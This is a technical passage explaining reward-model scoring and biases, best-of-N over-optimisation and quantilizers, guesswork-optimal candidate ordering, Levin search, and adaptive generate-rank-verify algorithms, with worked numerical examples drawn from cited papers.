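Training therefore makes the largest updates on pairs that the model has in the wrong order. If three raters out of four choose A, the updates in the two directions cancel when σ(d) = 3/4, so the difference d is ln 3, or about 1.1. The difference reflects how reliably raters prefer A, not how much better A is, so a tiny improvement that every rater notices produces a large difference.

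When a reward model is trained only on comparisons between replies to the same prompt, its scores for different prompts are not comparable. Adding 10 to the score of every reply to one prompt changes none of the differences between those scores, so the loss stays the same. The comparisons therefore can't determine whether a poem with a score of 5 is better than tax advice with a score of 3.

### Every one-word answer in order

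If the possible replies are short enough, we can list a reward model's whole ordering. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* for replies of a single token, which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. They used ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nearly all from the top twenty of a public leaderboard. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000 replies, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000.

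Two of the models came from the same developer. The one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, with a score of 4.56, and "felicity" second, with slurs and words for violence last. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, with 3.36, and .assertFalse, a fragment of computer code, last, with −11.43. The word "homosexuals" was second from last. Christian and colleagues think such words appear disproportionately in the rejected replies in the training data, so models learn to give them lower scores even where they are harmless.

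The researchers also compared the models' rankings with those of 12,515 users of the website EloEverything, who had made 1.8 million choices between pairs drawn from about 7,500 things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 between a reward model and these users, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a model and the users put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two models about 78%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one put "Sports bra" first. The users ranked "Universe" first, while the models put it at 320 on average. "Black people" was around 200th for the users and 6,591st for the models. The users are not a representative sample, so it is uncertain how far the models differ from human opinion in general, but this doesn't affect the disagreement between models.

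The reward models' ranking of answers for the "worst thing ever" was not the reverse of their ranking for the best, because code fragments scored badly on both questions and evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both. Many of the models also favoured common words, even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. Human raters show a similar preference for familiar text.

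### Preferences inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a scoring layer to an existing language model and training the result on comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the underlying model explains the split between love and freedom. They used psychologists' word lists for two kinds of value, agency ("success", "skills") and communion ("love", "friends"). Over 27 positively worded prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The Llama and Gemma language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words before they were turned into reward models.

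The researchers then trained their own reward models from the two bases with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, and even that many did not close the gap between either of these bases and a third, Qwen. Preference data presumably contain few comparisons that bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so the reward model's ranking of the two depends on the base model's inductive bias.

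### Length and other surface features

The best-known fault of reward models is length bias, a tendency to score long replies highly whether or not they help. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A model without length bias should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

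All five models failed this test, but in different directions. The oldest did no better than chance on answers of normal length and often ranked the correct answer first once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long replies, were more likely to rank a short wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was long. It is therefore no longer true as a general rule that reward models favor long replies.

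Fein and colleagues corrected length bias inside the reward models. They averaged a model's internal activations over padded answers and over short ones, took the difference as a "length direction", and removed the component along it from every activation before the final scoring step. When they used the corrected scores to choose the best of 64 answers to new maths problems, the correlation between score and length almost vanished. Accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias had been reducing accuracy very little on this task.

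The same correction had mixed results on other biases. On questions that the models ranked correctly without a suggestion from the user, they sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases when the user suggested a wrong answer. Removing an "agreement direction" also reduced agreement with users who were right. Adding a phrase of doubt to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average, and the correction helped with this bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias tends to redirect optimisation towards the others, because reward models rely on several correlated features at once.

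### Implicit reward models

A language model can also rank replies without a separate scoring layer. Suppose we train a model to earn high scores r while penalising it, with strength β, for moving away from a reference model. The best possible result gives each reply y the probability π(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z, where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z makes the total equal 1. Solving for the score gives

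r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when two replies are compared. Any language model therefore defines a score through the ratio of its probabilities to those of a reference model, and developers can train this score directly with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls a language model used this way an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the prompt and reply.

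An implicit reward model is also a generator, but it can rank replies perfectly and still almost never write a good one. Its score for a reply depends on the ratio of two probabilities, and both can be tiny. Suppose the reference model gives all correct replies together a probability of one in a billion, and training triples the probability of each correct reply while leaving the wrong ones almost unchanged. Every correct reply then scores about β ln 3 above every wrong one, so the ranking is perfect, but the model still produces a correct reply only about once in 330 million samples.

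Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this and demonstrate it with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. Their implicit reward model generated no correct cycles, yet it ranked a true cycle above a false one in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%.

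Implicit reward models often do rank less accurately than explicit ones, but for a different reason. Training an implicit model raises the probability of the particular tokens in a chosen reply. Making "Yes" more probable as the first word makes other first words, including "Certainly", less probable. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to rank agreement above disagreement, using a few hand-written replies. On paraphrases of these replies, the explicit models were right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. In a less extreme test on ordinary chat data, the implicit models also did worse on paraphrased or translated replies, but they matched or beat the explicit ones when the subject changed to maths or code.

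### How hard best-of-N selects

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N replies and a reward model chooses the one it scores highest. The amount of selection depends only on N, which we can show using each reply's percentile, the share of the language model's replies that score lower. The chosen reply's percentile is below u only if all N replies' percentiles are, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the chosen reply's percentile, N·u^(N−1), compared with 1 for a single random reply.

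The usual measure of how far selection moves the outputs is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old one. The logarithm of N·u^(N−1) is ln N + (N − 1) ln u. The average of ln u for the winner is −1/N, so the divergence is

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17. The returned reply is typically about 24 times (e^3.17) as likely as it would be without selection.

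| N | Divergence | Winner's average percentile | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5 | 47% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6 | 92% |

The formula assumes that no two replies tie, so it is an upper limit for real models. For example, a model that always writes the same reply has a divergence of 0 for every N.

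Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point to the last column. By N = 64, the outcome depends heavily on how well the reward model ranks the top 1% of replies. Standard reward-model tests average accuracy over all kinds of pairs, so they barely cover these top replies.

### Over-optimisation

Suppose a language model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. The reward model ranks every correct reply above every ordinary wrong one, but it has a blind spot. One reply in 1,000 is a wrong answer of an unusual kind that gets the highest score of all. Best-of-N succeeds if the sample includes a correct reply and none of the unusual ones:

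| N | Chance of returning a correct reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 25 | 97% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

The average score rises all the way down the table, while true quality peaks at about N = 25 and then falls. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. The reward model in the example still ranks a correct reply above an incorrect one in 99.9% of comparisons.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the first systematic measurements at OpenAI in 2022. They used a large reward model as the standard of true quality and trained smaller ones on its judgements. As they optimized harder for a smaller model's score, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, the larger model's score rose and then fell.

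Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how large the damage can be. They measure the reward model's error by ε², its average squared error on the language model's ordinary replies. The other quantity is coverage, C, which is large when the language model seldom writes replies of the quality we want. If the ideal is to return a random correct reply and 20% of replies are correct, C is 5. Up to constants and logarithms, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most

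C/N + √(N·ε²).

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good reply. The second term grows because selection can make a rare reply up to N times as likely, which magnifies the effect of the reward model's error on that reply. In the example above, an error of about 1 on one reply in 1,000 makes ε² equal to 0.001. The second term is then 0.16 at N = 25 and reaches 1, the whole quality scale, at N = 1,000.

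Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases, and that no selection method can guarantee a loss much below √(C·ε²). Best-of-N can match that limit, apart from a logarithmic factor, if N is well chosen and the ideal never makes any single reply vastly more likely than the language model does. Without the second condition, its loss can shrink only as fast as ε^(2/3). When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large as ε.

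Their remedy separates the number of samples from the strength of selection:

1. Sample N replies and score them.
2. Give each reply the weight (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. Here β is a setting, and the method chooses λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the replies, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

Four replies have scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With β = 2, λ is 0, and the replies' chances of being chosen are 50%, 37.5%, 12.5% and 0. With β = 1, λ is 1.5, and only the top two can be chosen, with chances of 62.5% and 37.5%. With β = 0.25, the top reply is always chosen. For a given β, a reply's probability can grow by at most a fixed factor, however many samples we draw, so a rare reply that the reward model overrates can't dominate.

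In one test of grade-school maths with a weak reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the language model alone, while the remedy raised it by 0.9%. With a stronger reward model, best-of-N did slightly better than the remedy, at 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the other differences were too small to be significant. The comparison also favoured the remedy, because the researchers tuned β but fixed N at 8,192.

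### Which errors cause the fall

Later work explains why some reward models survive heavy selection. A very high score can mean a very good reply or a very large error, and which is more likely depends on how often large errors occur. Gui and colleagues treat the score as true quality plus an error and derive what happens to best-of-N as N grows:

| Errors in the score | Quality of the returned reply |
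|---|---|
| Bell curve, the same for all replies | Keeps improving |
| Laplace distribution (large errors more common) | Improves, then levels off |
| Heavy tails (very large errors fairly common) | Returns to the quality of a random reply |
| Bell curve, but wider for bad replies | Can end below a random reply |

In the last case, bad replies reach the extreme scores more often simply because their scores vary more. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this case for replies that are either correct or incorrect. The highest of n draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Suppose correct replies have the higher mean (μ_c against μ_w) and incorrect ones the larger spread (σ_w against σ_c). The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct score at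 about

n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1.5 and the spreads are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 90 samples. If the larger spread is 1.25 instead, it happens at about 66 million samples, so a small change in the spread can determine whether anyone ever sees over-optimisation.

Yano and colleagues tested six well-regarded reward models and often found the risky pattern, in which correct replies score higher on average but incorrect replies' scores vary more. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores as they arrive, assumes that the curve with the higher average belongs to the correct replies, and stops sampling near the predicted crossing. With a reward model prone to over-optimisation, the method improved accuracy on the affected datasets and saved computation without an answer key.

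At moderate N, the problem seems to be limited. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, using a 2024 dataset with 32 replies to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all in Python programming, the top-scoring eighth of replies was worse than average. One of those reward models did best at N = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others did worse than a random choice as soon as N exceeded 1, and had lost 8 to 17 points by N = 32. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted these failures almost as well as a measure based only on the top scores, so a blind spot as well hidden as the one in the example may be unusual. But these tests don't show what would happen with 1,000 replies.

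### The top reply or one of the good ones

When the top score may be an error, a system can sample from the upper part of the ordering instead of returning the top reply. Jessica Taylor proposed one such method, the quantilizer, in 2016. A 10% quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth of a model's outputs, for example by sampling 100 replies and returning any of the best ten. A quantilizer with fraction q makes no reply more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the original model. If some replies carry a hidden harm, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the original model. This bound holds whatever errors the score contains.

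In the example with the blind spot, the top tenth of replies contains only the unusual wrong answers (0.1% of all replies) and correct ones (9.9%). A 10% quantilizer is therefore right 99% of the time, and drawing more samples doesn't lower its accuracy. Best-of-25 is right 97% of the time. Both methods move the outputs about equally far on average, with a divergence of about 2.3, but best-of-25 can make a single reply up to 25 times as likely, while the quantilizer can make it at most 10 times as likely.

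The fraction q still has to be chosen. At q = 1%, unusual answers make up a tenth of the remaining answers, and accuracy drops to 90%. At q = 50%, most of the remaining answers are ordinary wrong ones, and accuracy is only 40%.

If the score is accurate, sampling at random from the high-scoring replies gives a worse result than taking the best one. The best of 100 replies is at the 99th percentile on average, while a 10% quantilizer averages the 95th. The loss is much greater when good replies are rare. If one reply in 10,000 solves a hard problem and the reward model ranks it highest, a 10% quantilizer returns it with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, while best-of-N returns it with enough samples.

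Returning the top reply assumes that expected quality keeps rising with the score up to the highest ranks that N samples reach. Gui and colleagues prove that under this condition a larger N never lowers expected quality. Quantilizing needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but it assumes that the language model's own replies are seldom harmful, since it can multiply any harm by up to 1/q. It also assumes that acceptable replies are common enough to fill much of the chosen fraction q.

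Tests of intermediate methods have found small gains. Soft best-of-N is more likely to return a reply with a higher score, but does not always return the top one. In Gui and colleagues' data, one version of it was on average 0.7 percentage points more accurate than best-of-32, and a limit on N chosen separately for each task was 0.9 points more accurate. In the six combinations with bad top scores, both gained about 9 points. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots and found a modest benefit, though no single setting was best throughout. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) returns the top reply after subtracting a penalty from the scores of atypical replies, which the reward model is more likely to misjudge.

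The evidence favours returning the top-scoring reply when there are a few dozen replies and the reward model has done well on similar tasks. Sampling among the good replies makes more sense when there are hundreds or thousands of replies, or when one rare bad reply would do serious harm. If a checker is available, the system can instead check replies in order of score, so an overrated reply wastes only one check.

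## Which candidate to test first when answers can be checked

A checker keeps invalid candidates from reaching the user, so a poor ordering wastes time but does not produce wrong answers. If several candidates are valid, the ordering also determines which one the search finds first. In the simplest case, we can prove which ordering is fastest.

### Guessing in order of probability

Suppose exactly one of four candidates is valid, and their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If we test them in that order, the expected number of guesses is

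1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + 4 × 1/8 = 1.875.

The lowest expected number that any order can achieve is the guesswork, which Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2024), in *Maximal Guesswork Leakage*, use to measure how easily an adversary could find a secret. Testing the most probable candidate first, then the next most probable, always achieves it. An exchange argument proves this:

1. Take any order in which a candidate A comes immediately before a more probable candidate B, and swap them.
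2. If A is valid, the search now takes one guess more. If B is valid, it takes one guess fewer. If any other candidate is valid, nothing changes.
3. The expected number of guesses therefore changes by P(A) − P(B), which is negative, so the swap helps.
4. Every order that isn't in decreasing order of probability contains such a pair, so we can always improve it.

In the example, testing the second candidate before the first would raise the expected number from 1.875 to 2.125.

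Listing programs in this order can be hard because there are so many. Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search*, use a neural network to assign a probability to each choice in building a program, based on the user's examples. The program's probability is the product of these probabilities. Their algorithm, Heap Search, builds large programs from smaller pieces and keeps a queue of the most promising candidates for each type of piece. It outputs every program exactly once, most probable first. An older algorithm gives the same order, but Heap Search produced 2.35 times as many programs in the same time. Length-first enumeration is the special case where a program's probability depends only on its length and falls as length grows.

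### Guessing without a memory

A language model that samples replies independently has no record of its earlier attempts, so it can give the same wrong answer many times. Computers that search in parallel without coordinating have the same problem, which *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (Cohen, 2026) mentions as one reason to guess at random.

If a guesser draws candidate x with probability q(x) on every guess, it needs 1/q(x) guesses on average to reach x. The expected number of guesses is therefore the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all candidates, where p(x) is the probability that x is valid. Setting q = p makes every term 1, so the sum is 4, the number of candidates. Drawing all four with equal probability also gives 4, so sampling from p saves no guesses on average. Half of the guesses drawn from p go to the first candidate, even after it has failed, while each of the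 least likely candidates takes eight guesses on average to appear.

The best distribution is between these two. A small increase in q(x) reduces the expected number of guesses at the rate p(x)/q(x)². When q = p, this rate is 2 for the most probable candidate and 8 for the least probable ones, so it pays to move some probability to the unlikely candidates. When q is uniform, it pays to move some the other way. The rates are equal when q is proportional to the square root of p:

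| Probability of being valid | Share of guesses | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 36.9% | 2.7 |
| 1/4 | 26.1% | 3.8 |
| 1/8 | 18.5% | 5.4 |
| 1/8 | 18.5% | 5.4 |

The expected number of guesses is now (0.707 + 0.5 + 0.354 + 0.354)², or about 3.66. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that no other q does better, using the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

(Σ√p)² = (Σ √(p/q) · √q)² ≤ (Σ p/q) · (Σ q) = Σ p/q.

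The last step holds because the values of q sum to 1. The left-hand side doesn't depend on q, and square-root sampling reaches it exactly.

The gain is small with four candidates but can be enormous with more. Suppose the answer is a string of 20 bits, and each bit is independently 1 with probability 10%:

| Method | Expected guesses |
|---|---|
| Most probable string first | about 1,620 |
| Random draws in proportion to √p | about 12,100 |
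| Random draws in proportion to p | 1,048,576 |

Each extra bit multiplies the expected number of guesses by 1.6 for square-root sampling and by 2 for sampling from p. For long strings, the number for guessing in order also grows by a factor of about 1.6 per bit, so a guesser without memory loses comparatively little if it flattens its distribution. With infinitely many candidates, flattening can be essential. Fijalkow and colleagues give the example of probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Guessing in order takes 2 guesses on average and square-root sampling takes 5.83, but the expected number for sampling from p is infinite.

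A guesser should flatten its distribution even more if long searches carry especially large penalties. Kumar, Sunny and colleagues (2020), in *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?*, derive a general rule for such cases. If the first guess adds a penalty of 1, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, the best distribution to guess from is proportional to the cube root of p.

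Flattening also protects against overconfidence. Suppose a model assigns our four candidates 97%, 2%, 0.5% and 0.5%, although the true probabilities are still 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Guessing in order still takes 1.875 guesses on average, because it depends only on the ranking, which is correct. Sampling also depends on the sizes of the probabilities. It takes 63 guesses on average with the model's probabilities and 7.4 with their square roots.

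Developers can flatten a language model's probabilities by raising its temperature above 1, the setting that leaves them unchanged. Square-root sampling is the same as sampling at temperature 2 for one-token answers, but not for longer ones, because temperature rescales each token's probabilities separately. The case for square-root sampling assumes that the system can keep trying. If it has only one attempt, it should choose its most probable answer.

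### Probability per unit of cost

Some candidates take much longer to test than others. Suppose candidate A is valid with probability 70% and takes 10 minutes to test, while B is valid with probability 30% and takes 1 minute. Testing A first takes 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 10.3 minutes on average. Testing B first takes 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 minutes, so the less likely candidate should go first.

*The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013, an online reissue of a 1980s paper) states the general rule using a gambler. A casino offers many bets with the same prize but different prices and chances of winning. To spend as little as possible before winning, the gambler should always take the remaining bet with the highest probability of winning per dollar. In our example, the probability per minute is 7% for A and 30% for B.

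Duris (2015), in *Error bounds on the probabilistically optimal problem solving strategy*, supplies the proof that Solomonoff left out. It is the exchange argument again, with costs. If A comes immediately before B, we pay for A's test unnecessarily when only B would have succeeded, and the reverse order has the opposite risk. Testing A first adds this much to the expected cost, compared with testing B first:

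(chance that all earlier candidates failed) × (p_B·t_A − p_A·t_B).

Here p is a candidate's probability of success and t is the time its test takes. The difference is positive exactly when p_B/t_B is greater than p_A/t_A. In the example it is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 minutes. Mistakes near the end of the ordering matter less, because the search often stops before reaching them. If an earlier candidate succeeds 80% of the time, the same mistake adds an average of only 0.46 minutes.

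### Levin search

The rule requires knowing the cost of each test in advance, but nobody can tell in general how long a program will run, or whether it will ever stop. In 1973 Leonid Levin found a way around this. Levin search gives each program a share of the available time that depends on its length, and Solomonoff describes a version that works in rounds:

1. Choose a total time limit of T steps.
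2. Run each program p for at most T × 2^(−|p|) steps, where |p| is its length in bits, and check any output. The checking counts towards the steps.
3. If no output passes, double T and start again.

In a prefix code, the shares 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1, so a round never takes more than T steps. A valid program that needs t(p) steps, including the check, succeeds as soon as T reaches 2^|p|·t(p). Doubling can overshoot this value by a factor of up to 2, and the earlier rounds together take less time than the last one. The whole search therefore takes less than 4 × 2^|p|·t(p) steps. (Solomonoff gives the factor as 2, which is right when there is no overshoot.)

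This amounts roughly to testing programs in order of 2^|p|·t(p), or equivalently of |p| + log₂ t(p). Adding one bit of length counts the same as doubling the running time, so a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps ties with a 10-bit program that takes about a million. This ordering favours programs that finish soon as well as short ones, whereas the Kolmogorov complexity of an object counts only the length of its shortest program. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out that the method also needs a fast checker, because an arbitrary program can output anything.

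Levin search is optimal in one theoretical sense. Suppose some unknown program solves every instance of a problem, and its running time grows with the square of the instance's size. Levin search's running time then grows at the same rate, as long as checking is no slower, because the factor 2^|p| doesn't depend on the instance's size. Computer scientists call such a factor a constant, but it can be enormous. At a billion steps per second, finding a 50-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps could take more than 36 years. For a 100-bit program, about the length of 12 characters of text, it could take 40 million billion years.

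Practical versions reduce the factor by making useful programs more probable. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical versions, which rely on a carefully chosen programming language and reuse subroutines from easier problems. The rounds above also work with any prior if we replace 2^(−|p|) with the program's prior probability. If a good prior assigns a 100-bit program a probability of one in a thousand, the factor is 1,000 instead of 2^100.

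### A lower limit for searches that see only a score

Levin's formula gives an upper limit on how long the search can take, but it doesn't rule out a much faster method. In *The program is still there, and searching for it obeys a conservation law*, Silva (2026) proves a nearly matching lower limit for a large group of methods, including Levin search and evolutionary searches. These methods look for a program that generates a given sequence, and their only information about each candidate is its score, the number of symbols it gets right.

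A score helps if it rises when part of the program is right. Silva defines the coupling width as the largest number of choices in a program that must all change together before the score moves. In one family of programs with 20 unknown two-way choices, the best possible score-based search has to try this many candidates on average:

| Coupling width | Candidates tried |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 5 | 63 |
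| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 524,000 |

When the coupling width is 1, the search can settle one choice at a time. At a width of 20, every partly correct program gets the same score as a completely wrong one, so the scores can't guide the search. Silva proves in general that the worst-case number of candidates grows exponentially with the coupling width.

Knowledge about the problem can reduce the width. Silva's "conservation law" limits how much this helps: each bit of knowledge built into the search at most halves the number of candidates that remain to be tried. Up to a small correction,

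(bits of knowledge) + log₂(candidates tried) ≥ 0.995 × K(s),

where K(s) is the length of the shortest program for the sequence s. The factor 0.995 applies to Silva's set of 54 possible operations and approaches 1 for larger sets. If the shortest program has 50 bits and we build in 30 bits of knowledge, the worst case still requires trying nearly a million candidates. With no knowledge, the number approaches 2^K(s), so a search that sees only scores can't avoid Levin's factor of 2^|p| in the worst case.

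The law requires a score that shows only whether a candidate reproduces the whole sequence, and a single correct program that is as complex as a random pick from the search space. These demanding conditions are close to those of guessing a random password, so exponential search effort is unsurprising. The more general result about coupling width is more informative because it shows what makes partial scores useful.

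A method can avoid this limit by using information beyond the score. In a closely related family where all the choices are coupled, the correct program can be computed from the first term of the sequence with a few arithmetic operations per choice. Such shortcuts work only for some kinds of program. Silva's system combines them with a search by score and found programs for 2,383 of 3,914 integer sequences and cellular automata. Many of these targets were duplicates, and the programs covered 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones. Each program was shorter than the terms it was given and correctly predicted terms it was not given.

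### When a reply is worth verifying

Current systems usually sample candidate replies from a language model, rank them by a reward model's score, and send the best ones to a slower checker such as a full test suite. The system can always generate another reply, so it has to choose between checking one it already has and generating more. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) work out the best policy for this choice.

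Let g be the compute needed to generate and score one reply, and v the compute needed to verify one. A reply with score r passes verification with probability h(r). For now, assume that h and the distribution of scores are known. The goal is to find one valid reply using as little compute as possible.

Let J be the minimum expected work needed to do this from scratch. If the system discards a reply r, it still has to do that work. Verifying the reply takes v units of work but saves J with probability h(r). The system should therefore verify exactly when h(r)·J > v, or equivalently when h(r) is above the threshold τ = v/J.

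To find τ, note that generating a reply costs g, and under the best policy this must equal the expected benefit of having the option to verify it. That benefit is h(r)·J − v if the reply is worth verifying and zero otherwise. Substituting J = v/τ gives

v × E[max(h(r) − τ, 0)] = τ × g,

where E is the average over the scores of new replies. As τ rises, the left side can't increase and the right side grows, so there is exactly one solution. The lowest expected cost is then v/τ.

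Suppose 20% of replies get a high score and pass half the time, while the rest pass only 5% of the time. Generation costs 1 and verification costs 10. If τ lies between 5% and 50%, only high scores contribute to the average:

10 × 0.2 × (0.5 − τ) = τ, so τ = 1/3.

The system should verify only the high-scoring replies, at an expected cost of 10/(1/3) = 30. Adding up the steps gives the same total. One reply in ten is both high-scoring and valid, so on average the system generates ten replies, at a cost of 10, and verifies two of them, at a cost of 20. If it verified every reply, each would cost 11 and succeed 14% of the time, for an expected cost of about 79.

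Going back to verify the low-scoring replies isn't worthwhile, even though they have already been generated, because verifying one takes 10 units of work and saves only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 on average. But in this example, the system should verify every reply if verifying one takes less than about 0.56 times as much work as generating one.

### Searching without knowing the threshold

A real system knows neither h nor the distribution of scores, and both change from prompt to prompt. Reward-model scores are not probabilities of passing, so the system can't simply compare them with τ. Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm, ADAP, uses only the order of the scores. It works in rounds, which become larger until a reply passes. With the costs above, the first four are:

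| Round | New replies | Maximum number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 32 | 12 |
| 3 | 64 | 24 |
| 4 | 128 | 48 |

After that, both numbers keep doubling. In each round, ADAP adds the new replies to those it has not yet verified, ranks them all, and checks them from the highest-ranked down. In our example, it has about a two-thirds chance of succeeding in the first round. On a harder prompt, it moves on to larger samples without estimating the difficulty first.

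If higher-scoring replies are always at least as likely to pass as lower-scoring ones, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy with full information. The proof compares each round with the best threshold. Once a round is large enough for that threshold, it fails at most 16% of the time. If it fails, the next round fails at most 2% of the time, and the one after that less than 0.04%. The cost no more than doubles from one round to the next, so the rare long searches add little to the average. The bound matters because it holds for every prompt, however hard, although a factor of 154 is too large to forecast the cost usefully.

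Without some assumption of this kind, no algorithm can have such a guarantee. Suppose replies fall into 100 equally common groups that can be told apart by their scores, and the valid replies are exactly those in one group. Generating a reply takes 1 unit of work and verifying one takes 100. A system that knows the right group generates 100 replies on average and verifies one, which takes 200 units. A system that doesn't know the right group has to try about half the groups before finding it, which brings the total to 5,150 units, about 26 times as much.

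Dughmi and colleagues prove a general version of this. They count the largest number of groups of replies such that any one of them might be the only valid group. In the worst case, every algorithm's work is at least the informed optimum multiplied by a quarter of this number, or by a quarter of v/g if that is smaller. In the example, the number of groups and v/g are both 100. If a higher score can't lower the chance of passing, the number of groups falls to 1, because whenever one group is valid, all the groups with higher scores must be valid too.

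The assumption holds only approximately in practice. Averaged over many problems, replies with higher scores were more often correct in both coding and mathematics. Within individual problems, a correct reply outscored an incorrect one 87% of the time on average in coding, but only 60% in mathematics. On 30% of the mathematics problems, the scores did no better than chance. A reward model that misjudges some of the replies it scores highest would also violate the assumption.

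### Results on mathematics and coding

Dughmi and colleagues tested ADAP on problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament and on medium and hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Small open models with 7 and 3 billion parameters wrote 512 answers to each problem. The checker compared mathematical answers with the published ones and ran programs on hidden tests. The researchers kept only the problems with at least one correct answer, 27 in mathematics and 83 in coding. Verification again took ten times as many resources as generation.

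They compared ADAP with fixed plans, which always generate the same number of answers and verify the same number from the top:

| Method | Mathematics: cost | Mathematics: success | Coding: cost | Coding: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan for each trial, chosen in hindsight | 602 | 100% | 180 | 100% |
| ADAP | 1,819 | 100% | 748 | 100% |
| Best fixed plan at about the same cost as ADAP | 1,816 | 74% | 746 | 88% |
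| Cheapest fixed plan that always succeeds | 5,330 | 100% | 4,102 | 100% |

A fixed plan has to be large enough for the hardest problem, so it uses far more compute than the easy ones need. When verification took anywhere from 1 to 30 times as much compute as generation, the fixed plan that always succeeded used between 2.8 and 7.2 times as much compute as ADAP.

ADAP still needed three to four times as many checks as the plans chosen in hindsight. No real system could use those plans, because choosing them requires knowing which answers are correct. The hindsight plans needed about 9 checks per coding problem and 46 per mathematics problem, which reflects the better ranking in coding.

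Knowing in advance how hard a problem is can save more compute than adapting during the search. In another comparison, the researchers sorted the problems by how often the model solved them and chose the best plan for each difficulty class. With two classes, this used more compute than ADAP, but with ten it used about half as much in mathematics and 63% as much in coding. The comparison favours this method because it uses the correct answers to sort the problems and choose the plans. A developer would have to predict difficulty from past problems, and the predictions could fail when users ask new kinds of questions.

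The results don't cover problems that the model can't solve. ADAP stops only when an answer passes, so on such a problem it would keep generating and checking answers forever unless the developer set a limit.

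## How much of a ranked set of strings a generator can produce

The theory of language generation studies a generator that has to infer from examples which strings are valid. The generator has no checker and never stops, whereas a search with a checker can stop as soon as one candidate passes. The question is how many of the valid strings, especially the high-ranked ones, the generator can produce.

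### A game with an unknown target

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced the game between an adversary and a generator that Ganju and colleagues later built on. The adversary secretly picks the target language, an infinite set of strings, from a numbered list that both players know. It then reveals the target's strings one at a time, in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. After each one, the generator outputs a string. It succeeds, or "generates in the limit", if from some step on every output is a target string that the adversary has not yet revealed. The generator gets no feedback on its outputs and no examples of strings outside the target.

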